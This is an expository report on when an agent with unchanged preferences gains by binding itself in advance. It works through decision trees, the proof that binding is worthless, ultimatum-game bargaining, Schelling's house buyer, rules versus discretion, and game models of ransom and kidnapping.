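# Binding oneself in advance against an offer one would accept, with unchanged preferences

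## What the question asks, and when binding is worthless

Binding, also called precommitment, means doing something now that makes a later choice impossible or attaches a penalty large enough to deter it. For example, people put savings where they cannot reach them, sign contracts with penalty clauses, or tell friends about a resolution so that breaking it will be embarrassing. The practice interests economists and philosophers because an option that nobody has to take ought to do no harm, so a person who gives something up to remove one seems to get nothing in return.

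The usual explanation for binding oneself in advance is that people expect to change their minds. A narrower question is whether anyone could have reason to do so without expecting that. Could an agent (anyone or anything that makes choices) always want the same things and still pay beforehand to be unable to accept an offer it would otherwise accept?

### Ulysses, the shopper and changing preferences

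In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses must sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their ruin, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to tighten the ropes if he begs to be released. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, by the economist Strotz (1955), opens with this passage and develops a theory of precommitment. Strotz's consumer plans spending over time and weights each future pleasure by how far off it is. The weights change as the pleasures get closer, so the plan that looked best last month may not look best today. A person who foresees this can precommit, by closing off future options or attaching a penalty to them, or can choose the best plan among those he will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. His examples of precommitment include Christmas Clubs, which were savings schemes with poor returns, and his own decision to draw his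 academic salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest.

In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) discuss Strotz's theory using the example of a shopper. In the afternoon he prefers fish to meat for dinner, but he knows that at dinner time he will prefer meat. If he buys only fish, he has bound himself. Shefrin and Thaler point out that the expected change alone does not make this sensible, since he could just as well buy the meat he will want when he eats. Binding himself makes sense only if he also regards his afternoon preference as the right one.

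Preferences are time-inconsistent when the passage of time alone changes how a person ranks the same outcomes. *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) reports that some people would rather have $50 after one year than $100 after three, but many of them no longer favour the smaller sum when both payments are moved three years further off. A hyperbolic discount formula divides each sum by 1 + (k × delay), where k measures impatience. With k = 2 and delays in years, it reproduces this pattern.

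| When the person chooses | Value of the $50 | Value of the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Four and six years ahead | 50/9 = 5.56 | 100/13 = 7.69 |
| Three years later, one and three years ahead | 50/3 = 16.67 | 100/7 = 14.29 |

Today this person wants the $100, but in three years, having learned nothing new, they will take the $50. Making the $50 unavailable is therefore worth up to about $2.14 to them today.

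Exponential discounting has no such effect. If each year of delay multiplies value by a constant factor δ, the $100 is always worth 2δ² times as much as the $50, however far away the two payments are, so the ranking never reverses. Strotz called this the harmony case and noted that precommitment never attracts a person in it.

There is good evidence that shifting preferences lead to binding. Ainslie cites experiments in which animals peck a key whose only function is to prevent a later choice between a small immediate portion of food and a larger delayed one, and surveys of shoppers who buy tempting goods in small packages although the large ones are cheaper. Economists still study shifting preferences as changing utility functions, as in Shefrin's (2025) handbook chapter, *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*. This explanation can be set aside here because it does not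 apply to an agent whose preferences do not change.

### The three-part test

A case of the kind in question has to meet three conditions:

1. The agent would accept the offer when someone makes it.
2. The agent would pay beforehand to be unable to accept it.
3. The agent ranks final outcomes the same way throughout.

Ulysses meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because his preferences change. Before the voyage he prefers getting home to staying with the Sirens, but within earshot of the island he prefers staying. The shopper also fails the third condition.

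The impatient saver fails the test because an outcome, for this purpose, includes its calendar date. "$50 in 2030" is the same outcome whether one looks at it from 2026 or from 2029, and the saver's ranking of such dated outcomes reverses as time passes. The saver's preferences could be called stable if outcomes were described only by how far away they are, since the formula that produced the table never changed, k was 2 throughout, and a dollar one year away always got the same weight. Strotz separated two reasons for caring when something happens. He might value champagne on September 26 because that date is a certain distance away, or because it is his birthday. Only the weight based on distance changes as the date approaches.

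The third condition, unchanged preferences, matters because it keeps the standard for judging a person's conduct fixed. Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, argues that when a person's ranking of outcomes shifts, that standard shifts too, and there is no longer a single answer to which course was best by the person's own lights. She contrasts this with a story that goes back to David Hume. Farmer B can help farmer A with the harvest this week, and A can return the favour later. Each would most like to receive help without giving it, followed by mutual help, then no help at all, and would least like to help and get nothing back. When A's turn comes, A will do better by staying at home. B foresees this and does not help, so both harvest alone. A would have gained by being unable to stay at home, and neither farmer's ranking changed.

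"Unchanged preferences" can mean only that the agent's ranking of final outcomes stays fixed. More strictly, it can mean that the ranking of every later act stays fixed too, so that what the agent will prefer to do on reaching some point is what it already preferred, in advance, to do there. The first can hold without the second. For example, a person who dislikes plans with widely spread possible results may want, before a coin toss, to refuse a particular gamble if the coin lands heads, but want to take it once the coin has landed heads. This person always prefers more money to less, so their ranking of outcomes has not changed, but their ranking of taking and refusing the gamble has.

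The stricter reading would exclude such a person by definition, along with some of the most interesting cases. This report adopts the first reading because it leaves open whether a stable view of outcomes is enough to make binding pointless. But a critic can reply that something in the person who changes course after the toss has changed, even if the ranking of outcomes has not. Beliefs may change on either reading, since learning how a coin fell does not in itself change an agent's preferences.

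### Trees, plans and expected utility

A decision tree is a diagram of choices and chance events in the order in which they occur, with a probability on each branch that follows a chance event. The tree for Ulysses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has two choice points. At the first, he can sail free or have himself tied to the mast, which gets him home with some humiliation. If he sails free, he reaches the second, where he can stay with the Sirens or continue home with his dignity intact.

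A plan specifies at the start what to do at every later choice, including choices the agent may never reach. One plan open to Ulysses is "sail free, then continue home." It leads to the outcome he likes best when he sets out, but he will not carry out the second half.

Backward induction takes account of this by solving the tree from its last choices to its first, using the predicted later choices to evaluate the earlier ones. At the second choice point, the enchanted Ulysses will stay, so sailing free leads to a life on the island, which is worse than being tied to the mast. Decision theorists call an agent that reasons this way sophisticated, and one that aims for the best outcome in the tree without predicting its own later choices naive.

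Sophistication can leave a person worse off. In Thoma's own example, a person taking a coffee break wants to watch one episode of a television series but knows that after the first episode, a second will seem better than stopping. The sophisticated person therefore watches nothing, although at every moment one episode seems better than none. Resolute choice would avoid this loss. A resolute person carries out the plan they judged best at the start, even if a fresh comparison would later favour departing from it. It is disputed whether a rational agent can choose this way, or should ever need binding.

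When outcomes depend on chance, a ranking of outcomes is not enough, because the agent must also compare gambles. The ranking should at least be complete, meaning that the agent can compare any two outcomes, and transitive, meaning that if C is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A. Lotteries can then turn the ranking into a scale. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Cardiff has utility 1 and Amsterdam has utility 0, Bangkok has utility 3/4.

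The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a plan *s* that might end in any of several outcomes *z*:

V(*s*) = sum over all *z* of P(*z* given *s*) × u(*z*)

An expected-utility maximiser chooses the option for which this number is highest. "The probability of *z* given *s*" can be understood in more than one way, and the difference matters when a choice is evidence of something it does not cause. The simple setting described below does not require choosing between these interpretations.

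### Two senses of binding

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two abilities that are both called "binding". The first is a feature of the decision tree, which offers the agent an extra act besides accepting or refusing, such as pressing a button or signing a paper, that settles what it will do from then on. The second is a feature of the agent, which has no extra act available but has such unusual willpower that it does whatever it plans.

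Meacham makes the first sense exact by adding to each choice point in any decision tree one new act for every plan, which leads to the same outcome as following that plan would have. An agent in the enlarged tree can therefore always get a plan's outcome without making the later choices. A more modest version removes only some later options and leaves the rest of the tree as it was. An agent who pays to be unable to accept an offer uses this version, since the option to accept disappears or becomes too costly to take.

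Meacham also argues that willpower cannot be what helps an agent that always follows standard decision theory. If the agent plans to do what the theory recommends at each point, it would have done those things anyway. If it plans to do something else and goes through with the plan, it no longer always follows the theory. So when people say that such agents do better if they can bind themselves, they must mean binding as an extra act. Meacham allows that one could instead describe an iron will as the power to perform now a single act that leads straight to the end of the plan, in which case the two senses of binding are the same. From here on, binding means a change to the tree unless willpower is mentioned.

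### When binding is worth nothing

For a large class of agents and situations, binding never pays. Shefrin and Thaler mention a simple form of the result as standard consumer theory: a consumer cannot become better off by restricting the available choices. For choices spread over time the result needs more conditions. Alongside a fixed ranking of outcomes, they are these:

- The agent is alone and maximises expected utility.
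- The tree is finite, and the agent has described it correctly.
- The ranking of outcomes is complete and transitive.
- The agent remembers what it has done and learned.
- It updates its beliefs correctly, by conditionalising: on learning that something has happened, it drops the possibilities that this rules out and keeps the relative probabilities of the others.
- It places no value on the menu itself, that is, on which options are open to it apart from the one it takes.
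- Its surroundings do not respond to its plan or track it. Nobody adjusts an offer in the light of what the agent would do, and nobody has predicted it.

The proof rests on the way a plan's value adds up. Pick any choice point *n* in the tree. The outcomes to which a plan may lead divide into those that lie beyond *n* and those that the agent reaches by some other route. So the value of the plan is

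V(*s*) = P(*n*) × W(*n*) + R

where P(*n*) is the probability of reaching *n*, W(*n*) is the expected utility of carrying on from there as the plan prescribes, and R is the contribution of all the routes that miss *n*.

If we change only what the plan prescribes at *n*, P(*n*) stays the same because it depends only on chance and earlier choices. R stays the same because nothing on the other branches depends on what the agent would have done at *n*. Only W(*n*) can change. If the new choice raises it by *d*, the value of the whole plan rises by P(*n*) × *d*. So a better choice at *n* improves the whole plan, or makes no difference if the agent has no chance of reaching *n*.

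Because the agent at *n* remembers its past and has updated correctly, the expected utility it computes for each option is the same W(*n*) it would have computed in advance for the case in which it reached *n*. So the act that looks best at *n* is the one the best plan prescribes, or one exactly as good.

One can therefore start with the last choices in the tree, choose the best act at each, and work back to the beginning. A finite tree has last choices, and a complete and transitive ranking guarantees a best act at each of them. No step lowers the value of the plan, so the resulting plan is as good as any other, and the agent will carry it out if left to itself.

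Binding removes branches from the decision tree. Every plan that remains was available before, with the same value, so the best remaining plan cannot beat the one the agent was going to follow anyway. At best the agent loses nothing by binding itself, and any fee it pays to do so is a loss.

For Ulysses too, being tied up left no plan better than the best one he already had, which was to sail unbound and continue home. The ropes were valuable because he would not have followed that plan. Under the conditions above, the plan a person would carry out is as good as the best one available, so binding gains them nothing.

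Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, the agent receives $10, and a stranger then offers to exchange it for a 50% chance of $30. On tails, the agent receives some other sum and no offer. Let utility be proportional to money. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent accepts, because the gamble is worth $15. Before the toss, heads contributes 1/2 × $15 = $7.50 to the expected value of a plan to accept and 1/2 × $10 = $5 to that of a plan to refuse. Tails contributes the same amount to both. An agent that binds itself to refuse therefore loses $2.50 in expected value, plus any fee for binding. The $2.50 is the $5 gain from accepting after heads, multiplied by the probability of heads.

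The conclusion also holds for a risk-averse agent. Suppose the utility of a sum is its square root, so that each extra dollar adds less utility. The $10 then has utility 3.16 and the gamble 2.74, so the agent turns the stranger down. It also preferred to do so before the toss, since half of 3.16 is more than half of 2.74, so binding would make no difference. Binding would be worth paying for only if the agent's preference before the toss differed from its preference after it, and multiplying both utilities by 1/2 cannot change which is larger.

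If anything, an agent of this kind has reason to pay to keep its choices open. Strotz thought that uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities limits precommitment, because it makes people willing to pay for options that leave them more choices. In the example, the stranger's offer is such an option, worth $2.50 in advance.

In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, the economist Peter Hammond (2026) describes dynamic consistency as a match between planned and actual behaviour at later choice points. He notes that an expected-utility maximiser who reaches such a point should continue the earlier strategy or switch to one with the same expected payoff. His earlier work also argued for the converse. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, only an agent that maximises expected utility and conditionalises can plan to follow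 any path that it judges best at the start, whatever the decision tree. This version assumes that the agent reasons by backward induction, an assumption that defenders of resolute choice reject. If one grants it, departures from expected utility will open a gap between plan and conduct in some tree, and such a gap gives binding its value.

Hammond's 2026 paper is also the reason for requiring a correctly described decision tree. He observes that writers since Strotz have typically read the story of the Sirens as being about changing tastes. He uses it instead to motivate the idea of a tree that grows in ways the agent could not have modelled. An agent whose tree omits important possibilities can choose without error within that tree and still end up in disaster.

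Meacham's results on a closely related question show why the list needs conditions on surroundings and on the size of the tree. He asks when a decision rule would recommend itself, meaning that the plans its followers carry out are among those the rule ranks best. He first sets aside some obvious sources of trouble: an agent who knows that a coin landed heads but will have forgotten it by the time she can bet, one who values happiness now but will value only money later, and an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar without drinking but expects to drink if she goes. This leaves agents who conditionalise, whose utilities stay fixed, and who are practically certain to follow the rule. He shows that even for them, neither of the two main versions of expected utility theory always recommends itself. One of his counterexamples involves a predictor, and the other involves an infinite series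 of offers.

Each case below drops a condition from the list. Other people respond to the agent's plan, or predict it, when a bargainer chooses how little to offer, when a kidnapper decides whether a victim's family is worth threatening, and when a seller has predicted what the buyer will pay. A series of small offers may have no last offer, or the agent who faces it may have circular preferences. Merely having dessert on the menu can be a burden to a diner. Some people do not weigh gambles by expected utility, and their view of a gamble can change when a coin lands. A driver who cannot tell one motorway exit from the next lacks the memory that the proof relies on.

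## A low offer in bargaining

In bargaining, the other party bases its offer on what it predicts the agent would accept, so the agent's plan affects the offer. The ultimatum game is the simplest example. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide $10, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing. They play once, and both know the rules.

Suppose offers come in whole dollars and both players care only about how much money they receive themselves. The responder would accept $1, because $1 is better than nothing. (An offer of zero would leave her indifferent, so assume she turns that down.) The proposer can work this out, so he offers $1 and keeps $9.

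Now suppose the responder can bind herself to refuse anything under $6, and the proposer sees her do this before he makes his offer. A lower offer would leave him with nothing, while an offer of $6 leaves him $4, so he offers $6. The responder gets $6 instead of $1, which makes the binding worth up to $5 to her. On these assumptions she could do better still by binding herself to refuse anything under $9, since the proposer would rather have $1 than nothing.

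This passes the three-part test. The responder would accept $1 if the proposer offered it, she would pay beforehand to be unable to accept it, and she always prefers more money to less. It also passes on the stricter reading of "unchanged preferences". Before the game, she wants to take $1 if it is offered, and she still wants to take it when the offer comes. She expects no mistake or change of heart on her part. She pays so that the proposer will make a different offer.

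In the proof that binding is worthless, the value of a plan is P(*n*) × W(*n*) + R, where P(*n*) is the probability of reaching point *n*, W(*n*) is the payoff there, and R is the value of everything that happens elsewhere. Let *n* be the point at which the responder faces an offer of $1. Without binding, she is certain to reach *n* and gets $1 there, so the plan is worth 1 × 1 + 0 = 1. Binding lowers W(*n*) from 1 to 0, but it also lowers P(*n*) from 1 to 0 and raises R from 0 to 6, because the proposer sees that she is bound and offers more. The plan is then worth 0 × 0 + 6 = 6. The proof does not apply here because it assumes that binding leaves P(*n*) and R unchanged.

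### Why an announcement is not enough

The responder might hope to avoid the fee by simply announcing that she will refuse anything under $6. Whether this could work depends on what counts as a solution to a game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. "Offer $6" and "refuse anything under $6" form a Nash equilibrium. The proposer would get nothing by offering less, and the responder loses nothing by her policy because he never offers less. But if he did offer $1, she would accept it.

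In 1965, the economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter standard, subgame-perfect equilibrium. A subgame is the rest of a game from a point where the player about to move knows everything that has happened so far. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. After an offer of $1, the rest of the game is a single choice between $1 and nothing, and refusing is worse. So the equilibrium with the $6 offer is not subgame-perfect, which leaves only the one with the $1 offer. In a finite game whose players see every move, backward induction finds these equilibria, just as it solved the decision trees of a single agent.

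Binding makes the responder's announcement credible by removing her option to accept $1. Offering $6 then becomes the proposer's best move by the stricter standard as well.

### Schelling's house buyer

Selten's work followed questions that the economist Thomas Schelling had raised. Myerson (2009) notes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that Selten credited Schelling with asking how people manage to commit themselves to threats and promises, a problem that the game theory of the 1950s mostly assumed away. Schelling later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, though not the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he saw it in practice all the time.

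Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, starts with a range of prices at which both sides would rather deal than walk away. Each would concede rather than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other, so their situation doesn't determine which price in the range they will agree on. He argues that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

In his main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $18,000 would have left him $2,000 better off before the bet, but would now leave him $3,000 worse off. A seller who sees the bet and prefers $16,000 to no sale sells at $16,000, so the buyer never pays the forfeit.

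Schelling compares the bet with another way to make the buyer's claim true. If the house appeals to the buyer because it is close to his business, he could move the business, and the house really would be worth only $16,000 to him. The seller would believe him, but he would gain nothing by paying $16,000 for a house now worth $16,000 to him. With the bet, the house keeps its full value to him, but he loses the bet if he pays more than $16,000.

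Real bets of this kind are rare, but Schelling thought that negotiators often do something similar. Union officials who want $2 an hour but expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less than $2. The officials then could not accept $1.60 even if they wanted to. A government can also bind itself by negotiating under a law that its legislature will not have time to change.

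### What the other side has to know

If the responder binds herself in secret, the proposer still offers $1 because he does not know about the commitment, and she has to refuse it. Secret binding therefore never raises the offer and can only make her lose a deal.

Often the proposer will have seen some sign that she has bound herself but not be sure that she has. Let *p* be the probability he gives to her being unable to accept less than $6. Offering $6 leaves him $4 for certain. Offering $1 leaves him $9 if she is free to accept, which is worth 9 × (1 − *p*) on average. He offers $6 only if *p* is above 5/9, or about 56%. A larger demand needs more credibility. If she holds out for $9, he gives in only when the probability he gives to her being unable to accept less than that is above 8/9.

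It is reasonable to doubt a binding that somebody can undo. Schelling points out that the seller of the house could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so he would gain by agreeing. The buyer is safer if the third party is hard to reach, or if he has bet with so many people that buying them all out would cost too much.

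The proposer must also be able to raise his offer in response to the commitment. If he has already sent his offer, or his employer has forbidden him to go above $3, a responder who insists on $6 gets nothing, however visible and firm her commitment is.

### When the power to bind is itself a secret

People differ in how firmly they can bind themselves, and the other side may have no way to tell. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) examines this for promises. In the main example, a borrower offers an interest rate, an investor decides how much to lend, and the borrower then repays or defaults. If she defaults, a court hands her assets to the investor. A borrower with more assets has more to lose by defaulting, so she has more commitment power.

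A loan of size *i* brings the borrower a gain of 2*i* and costs the investor *i* + *i*²/2. An investor who is sure of repayment at interest rate *r* lends *i* = *r*, which leaves the borrower with *r* − *r*². If everyone knows she has assets of 0.75, she can credibly promise a rate of 0.5 and earns 0.25. If everyone knows she has only 0.1, the highest rate she can credibly promise is about 0.092, and she earns about 0.083. Li shows that when only the borrower knows what she has, rich and poor borrowers both earn about 0.083.

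A rich borrower cannot show that she is rich by making a more generous offer, because a poor one would copy it, take the larger loan and default. Suppose instead that both kinds offer 0.5 and that 80% of borrowers are rich. The investor lends 0.2, the rich borrower repays and earns 0.1, and the poor one defaults and earns 0.3. Now suppose a borrower offers slightly under 0.2. An investor convinced that she is rich would lend almost as much as before, and a rich borrower would earn about 0.16. A poor borrower would get a little less than 0.3 whatever the investor thought, so she has no reason to make this offer. The investor should therefore conclude that it comes from a rich borrower, which leads rich borrowers to abandon the shared offer of 0.5. The only outcome left is for everyone to offer 0.092, which is worse for both kinds of borrower and for the investor than if everyone had offered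 0.5.

The investor applies the Intuitive Criterion, a standard restriction on beliefs in game theory, when dismissing anyone who could only lose by making the surprising offer. Li proves that in every equilibrium that satisfies this criterion, everyone who makes a promise earns what the least committed among them would earn if that person's type were public. The theorem covers a single encounter. It assumes that the promiser always wants the other party to do more, but is more tempted to break the promise the more the other party does, and that a broken promise weakens the other party's reason to do more. It also assumes that stronger incentives cost the promiser more to honour, and that promisers differ only in how attractive breaking the promise is to them. Li notes that earlier work on repeated relationships reached the opposite conclusion.

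The theorem makes the visibility requirement stricter, though it is not about refusing low offers. It may not be enough for the proposer to know that people like the responder can bind themselves. He needs evidence that distinguishes her from those whose commitments are weak. In Li's application to credit ratings, each borrower gets the terms that suit the weakest borrower in her rating band.

### Who binds first

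The proposer may be able to bind himself too. Suppose he can commit to keeping at least $9, and the responder can commit to refusing less than $6. These are the results, with the proposer's money first:

| | Responder free | Responder bound |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer free | $9, $1 | $4, $6 |
| Proposer bound | $9, $1 | $0, $0 |

If the proposer commits first to offering $1 and the responder sees it, binding herself to refuse would cost her that dollar, so she doesn't bind herself and accepts the offer. Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, so the first person to make a firm offer wins.

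If the proposer and responder must decide simultaneously whether to bind themselves, the proposer has no reason to do so. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, explain that he makes the final offer anyway, so he can first see whether the responder has bound herself and then adjust his offer. In the table, binding (the bottom row) is never better for him than not binding (the top row), and it is worse if she has bound herself.

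In ordinary haggling neither side has the last word, and both have a reason to bind themselves. Schelling supposes that a buyer and seller bargain by letter, and that a commitment takes effect once signed, before the other side can read it. If the buyer commits to pay at most $16,000 while the seller commits to accept at least $19,000, they lose a sale that would have suited both. Someone who visibly cannot receive letters has an advantage, because no message can deter him from binding himself. Dutta (2023) treats this struggle to commit as a third way to model bargaining over time, alongside models of alternating offers and reputation.

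### A government that gains from a rule

The same reasoning applies to a government and the public. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) assume a government that has one fixed aim and knows the effects of its policies. They show that the government can still do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by following a rule.

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built. In illustrative figures, a household gains $30,000 from living by the river, floods would do $100,000 of damage per house, and a levee that prevents the damage costs taxpayers $50,000 per house.

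| Outcome | Household | Taxpayers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No house | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| House and levee | +30 | −50 | −20 |
| House, no levee | −70 | 0 | −70 |

Once the houses are built, the government builds the levee, because −20 is better than −70. Households foresee this and build. If a law prohibited the levee, they would expect to lose 70 and would stay away. The law is worth up to $20,000 per house to the government, which ranks the three outcomes in the same order before and after anyone builds.

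Kydland and Prescott give the general reason in a two-period model. The public makes its earlier decisions partly by predicting the government's second-period policy. A government that waits until the second period to choose that policy takes those decisions as given, while one that settles both policies at the start takes into account how the second policy influences them. The two governments choose the same policy only if this influence is zero or makes no difference to the government's aim. Kydland and Prescott stress that the government that waits is not short-sighted, since it considers all the future effects of each decision.

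Their best-known application is to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government free to choose inflation each year is therefore tempted to create a little more than people expect. People come to expect this, so inflation ends up higher and unemployment does not fall.

But a rule also binds in cases where an exception would be reasonable. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, describe a river that seldom floods but one year sweeps away the homes of people who had no reason to expect it. A government bound never to pay for flood damage could not help them. Buol and Vaughan suggest that a reputation for keeping one's word can sometimes replace a rule, and would leave room for an exception after a freak flood.

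### What people do in experiments

Real responders often reject small offers. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* reports a series of experiments in which 60–70% of responders in the standard ultimatum game rejected unfair offers. Chlaß and Miettinen report that proposers typically offer 40–50% of the money, and that responders are very likely to reject offers of 20% or less.

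Their own experiment tested binding directly. Pairs divided 12 euros, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. There were three versions. The first was the ordinary game. In the second, the responder began by naming a binding minimum, which the proposer saw before making an offer. In the third, both players could commit at the same time. A responder who cared only about money, and expected the same of the proposer, would demand 10 euros, because that leaves the proposer with the 2 euros he would get without an agreement.

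Responders asked for far less. They committed to roughly an equal split, or a little more, and were less aggressive than proposers in the ordinary game, although the incentives in the two positions are the same. When both could commit, proposers also committed to about half, despite having nothing to gain by it. In the later rounds of both versions with commitment, failed deals wasted almost no money, while refusals continued to cost players money in the ordinary game. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain the pattern best.

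Responders may also have been wise to hold back. Poulsen and Tan (2006), in *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, let proposers find out the responder's minimum for free before making an offer. As the experiment went on, more proposers checked the minimum, and more of them used it to earn as much as possible. But most of those who checked refused to offer more than half. A responder who binds herself to refuse less than $6 out of $10 could easily meet such a proposer and get nothing, so the full $5 gain depends on a proposer who cares only about money.

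Responders seem to get smaller gains more easily. Schmitt, Shupp and colleagues found in *Pre-commitment and personality* (2008) that offers rose when responders stated a binding minimum. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose both a minimum and a penalty for backing down from it. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was large enough to make the minimum credible.

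Experiments with delegates are harder to interpret. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) found that proposers earned significantly more when they bargained through an agent. Commitment cannot explain this, because the proposer's offer in this game is already take-it-or-leave-it. Fershtman and Gneezy suggest that a responder may accept an unfair offer from an agent who does not profit from it and would also be hurt by a refusal.

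### Anger as a commitment

A responder who resents an offer of $1 enough to refuse it has no need to bind herself. She does not meet the first condition of the three-part test, that she would accept the offer, because she would rather have nothing than a dollar that comes with an insult. If proposers know this, she will still get better offers than someone who would accept anything.

The economist Robert Frank proposed in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as anger and guilt evolved because they work as commitments. A person prone to anger will retaliate against a cheat even at a loss, and the emotion is hard to fake, so others treat that person with more care. This would explain how such a disposition could survive even though a person loses money each time it leads them to refuse an offer.

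The experiments on private rejection offer some support for the idea that anger works as a commitment. They included an impunity game, in which a responder who refuses an offer loses their own share but the proposer keeps theirs. Between 30% and 40% of responders still refused unfair offers, and the rate was similar when the proposer would never learn of the refusal. Those who refused in private were not punishing anyone, sending a message or making the result more equal. Such refusals are to be expected if anger commits people, because they would have to act on it without first checking whether refusing benefits them. But the refusals do not show how the disposition arose. People might also refuse out of self-respect, or from habits formed where others usually notice.

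Frank's proposal works only if proposers can recognise an angry responder before they make their offers. If they cannot, she gets the same offers as everyone else and loses money by refusing more of them. Poulsen (2007), in *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game*, models how responders with different minimum acceptable offers evolve alongside proposers who use information about those minimums in different ways. Responders end up with a larger share when proposers are more likely to get correct information and when it costs them less. A calculating responder might try to pass for an angry one, but Schelling doubted that a sophisticated negotiator could easily seem as obstinate as someone who really is.

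## A ransom demand

A responder who gets no deal in the ultimatum game is back where she started, but a kidnapper or blackmailer first puts the victim in danger of a loss, then offers to remove the danger for a price. Once the danger exists, paying can be the victim's best choice, just as accepting $1 was the responder's. But the victim would have been better off if the attacker had never appeared, so she binds herself in advance to prevent the offer, rather than to get a better one as the responder does.

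### The break-even point

Suppose a victim loses 100 by refusing a ransom demand and 40 by paying it, so the victim pays when faced with the demand. If attackers target known payers with probability 0.5, a known payer's expected loss is 0.5 × 40 = 20.

If the victim binds itself to refuse, it loses 100 in every attack, so its expected loss is 100 times the new probability of attack. That is less than 20 only if the probability falls below 0.2.

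| Probability of attack once bound | Expected loss | Change from binding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 better |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 better |
| 0.2 | 20 | none |
| 0.5 | 50 | 30 worse |

Below 0.2, the case passes the three-part test. The victim would pay the ransom if the demand came, but it would give up something beforehand to make itself unable to pay. It always ranks no attack above paying, and paying above refusing. As in bargaining, the proof that binding is worthless does not apply, because binding changes the probability that the victim will face the choice.

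More generally, binding helps if a refuser's probability of being attacked, divided by a payer's, is less than the ransom divided by the harm. Here the ransom is 40% of the harm, so binding has to prevent more than 60% of attacks. If the ransom were only 10% of the harm, binding would have to prevent more than 90%.

Attackers who have not heard of the policy, or do not believe it, will attack as before. Even if everyone who knows and believes it stays away, the victim gains only if those people would have carried out more than 60% of the attacks. If they would have carried out 40%, the probability of an attack falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and binding raises the expected loss from 20 to 30. The required share is higher if some attackers also want publicity and would attack anyway. If they account for 0.1 of the original 0.5, more than three quarters of the remaining attacks must come from people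 who know and believe the policy.

Unlike a commitment not to pay, kidnap insurance makes a ransom easier to bear. *Kidnap Insurance and its Impact on Kidnapping Outcomes* presents a model in which insurance benefits a risk-averse family as long as it does not increase the risk of kidnapping too much.

### Selten's kidnapper

The example assumes that the attacker will carry out the threat. But killing a hostage earns a kidnapper nothing, so a family might doubt that he would do it. Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, allowed for this by giving the kidnapper some chance of acting against his own interest. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, restate the game, which runs as follows:

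1. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage. If he does, he demands a ransom *D*.
2. The family offers an amount *C*, between zero and *D*.
3. With probability *a* × (1 − *C*/*D*), the kidnapper finds the offer insufficient and kills the hostage, although he gains nothing by it. The constant *a* is the chance that he does this if the family offers nothing.
4. Otherwise he chooses, in his own interest, whether to take the money and release the hostage or to kill.
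5. The police catch him with probability *q*. If he has released the hostage, the family gets its money back.

Backward induction solves the game. At step 4 the kidnapper always releases the hostage, because killing brings no ransom and at least as heavy a punishment. At step 2 the family weighs the cost of a higher offer against the lower risk of a killing. If the hostage's death would be a loss of *W*, the family pays in full any demand up to

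*D* = *a*/(1 + *a*) × *W*/(1 − *q*)

It offers less than the full amount if the demand is higher, so the kidnapper asks for this amount. His expected gain is *aW*/(1 + *a*) − *qX*, where *X* is his loss if the police catch him after a release. He goes ahead if this gain is positive.

Let *W* be 100, *a* be 0.25 and *q* be 0.2. The kidnapper demands 25 and the family pays. Since the police recover the money one time in five, this costs the family 20 on average. Offering nothing would mean a 25% chance of losing 100, which is worse. If better policing raises *q* to 0.5, the kidnapper raises the demand to 40, because the family now expects to get the money back half the time. But kidnapping becomes less attractive, because the kidnapper's expected gain falls from 20 − 0.2*X* to 20 − 0.5*X*.

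With the same payoffs, if the family has bound itself not to pay and the kidnapper knows this, he expects no ransom and some risk of capture. He therefore stays away, and the family's loss falls from 20 to 0. If he doesn't know and takes the hostage anyway, the family loses 25 on average instead of 20. Binding therefore has to prevent only 20% of kidnappings to break even, compared with 60% in the first example. The share is lower because Selten's kidnapper demands nearly as much as the family would be willing to pay, so the family loses only a little more by refusing than by paying.

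### Blackmail, and refusing without being bound

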